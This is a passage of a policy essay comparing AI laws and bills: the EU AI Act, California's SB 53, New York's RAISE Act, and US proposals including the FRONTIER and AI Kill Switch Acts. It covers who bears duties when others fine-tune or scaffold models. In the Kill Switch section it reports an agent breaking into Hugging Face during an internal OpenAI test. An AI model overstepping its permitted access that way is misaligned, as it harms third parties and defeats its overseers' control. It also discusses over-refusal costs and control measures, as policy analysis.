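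The European Union's AI Act divides the responsibility differently. It has rules for providers of general-purpose models and extra duties for providers of the most capable ones. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is in this second group. A code of practice from July 2025 describes how providers can meet these duties. Companies that sign it agree to add the foreseeable missing parts themselves when they test a model, by using the tools and scaffolds that people are likely to use, including those already in use around similar models. They also agree to test with the skill of a realistic attacker and to leave a margin for improvements made after the test.

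Guidelines that the European Commission published the same month say that somebody who modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Even DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training, at about a fifth of the original cost, would probably have fallen short of that threshold. Writing a scaffold involves no training, so it can't make the scaffold's author a provider under this rule. The author may still have duties under a separate part of the Act if the product is for a high-risk use, such as screening job applicants.

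For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the Californian and European thresholds are close together, at 30% and 33% of the original computing. For a model trained with ten times as much, the Californian threshold falls to 3% and the European one stays at 33%. Both have the same weakness because they measure how much computing the modifier uses. A company that uses a lot of computing to teach a model Finnish could become a provider, while someone who uses little to make it much better at hacking would not.

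California's current law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Its definitions, which Counsel Stack reproduces, again use a threshold of 10^26 operations, including any the developer uses for fine-tuning or other material modifications. Only someone who has used that much computing, or intends to, counts as a frontier developer, so a small firm that downloads a large model and fine-tunes it has no duties under the law. The original developer has to publish a new report if it substantially modifies the model, but not if someone else does.

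The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It also covered some models trained by distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. If a person used a model to do harm, the harm counted as the developer's only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable result, and the developer could reasonably have prevented it. Before the act became law, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. The act takes effect in January 2027.

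### The bills in Congress

The most detailed federal text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July. It would require a developer to publish a new risk report after a "substantial modification", which includes releasing a model's weights, letting customers fine-tune it or adding a feature, if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The definition is sensible because it covers changes in who has access to the model as well as changes to the model itself. But as in California, it applies only to changes the developer makes, so a hobbyist who writes a scaffold for published weights would not have to report anything.

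However, the developer would have to consider that hobbyist in advance. The bill covers any "foreseeable and material risk" that deploying a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. Deploying includes making the model available for other people to modify or combine with other software. In the asbestos case, the Supreme Court thought foreseeability too broad a test for deciding who paid damages, but it is a more reasonable basis for a duty to assess and publish.

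The bill also contains a version of the marginal-risk standard. It excludes the risk from information that people can find in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose model). A developer therefore can't defend its model by showing that a rival's model gives the same information, so developers whose models each add a little risk can't use one another's models as an excuse. But the bill counts help with weapons only if it is "not publicly available", and a developer could argue that whatever a free rival model offers is publicly available. A court might have to decide which phrase matters more.

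Harm that accumulates over many incidents gets less attention. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the two state laws with a federal draft from June 2026 and notes that only the state laws limit catastrophic risk to harm from a single incident. The July bill restored that limit. If criminals used one model to steal $1 million from each of 2,000 companies in separate attacks, the losses would total $2 billion, but the model would still not meet the definition.

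The threshold has a similar gap. Officials could raise it above 10^26 operations but could not lower it. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations, and somebody adds a part that improves it as much as using five times as many operations would. The result would perform like a model trained at the threshold, but the law would not apply to it.

| | Duty on the maker of the base system | Duty on whoever adds the part |
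|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Reasonable care over the model and most modified copies | The same, after large and expensive fine-tuning |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Under the code, tests that include likely scaffolds and tools | A provider's duties, if the change takes over a third of the original computing |
| SB 53 | Published plans and reports, with a new report after its own major changes | None, unless it used over 10^26 operations itself |
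| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Much the same, plus outside audits of large developers | Almost none |

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the June draft that the FRONTIER Act grew out of would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build models, but left them free to regulate how people use AI. Someone would then have had to decide whether connecting a model to a web browser counts as building it or using it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that, according to a November summary, the revised act would let states keep stricter laws of their own.

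Two newer proposals would give the government more power over models before anyone adds anything to them. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. This liability rule would put more of the cost of accidents on the maker of the base system. It probably wouldn't cover an attack that a user planned, since the model would be doing what somebody intended.

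Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months. At the pace AISI estimated in February, models would by then be able to complete hacking tasks about 14 times as long.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order an AI system shut down, might not cover the incident that prompted it. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent had broken into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, during an internal test. But according to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The operator must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. A company that gives its model's weights away might never earn that much from it, however dangerous the model becomes.

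### The cost of a mistake

A government that controls models too tightly will restrict many harmless uses. A model that refuses to help with anything an attacker might want is useless to a marketing department and may be useless to a security team. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that defenders would lose good tools while determined attackers trained their own. They also expect strict controls to leave a few companies in charge of the technology. One flaw in a popular model would then affect every product built on it, and few outsiders could study the model closely enough to find the flaw.

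If a government waits to regulate an AI system until somebody has added the missing part, the first evidence of danger may be an attack, and writing a rule can then take years.

An unnecessary restriction is easier to correct than a mistaken release. An official can lift a restriction on a hosted model in a day, although the work it prevented is lost, but nobody can take back a model's weights once they are published. This is a reason to be more careful about releasing weights than about letting customers use a hosted model, where the company can still watch for misuse and close accounts.

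Testing before release can reduce both drawbacks if the results are used for more than deciding whether to release the model. Narayanan and Kapoor think testing whether people can misuse a model is pointless, because people always can. They would rather have testers build the strongest attacks they can and warn the people who will have to defend against them. Outsiders should lead this work because developers have little reason to do it well. A company that finds a serious attack it can't prevent must either hold back its product or admit that it is releasing something dangerous.

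Under one principle from the law of accidents, responsibility should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. With a hosted model, this is often the host, who can see the requests. With open weights, it is the developer until the weights are released, because the developer can prevent the harm by delaying the release. After that, responsibility falls on the people who run email filters, repair software and check DNA orders.
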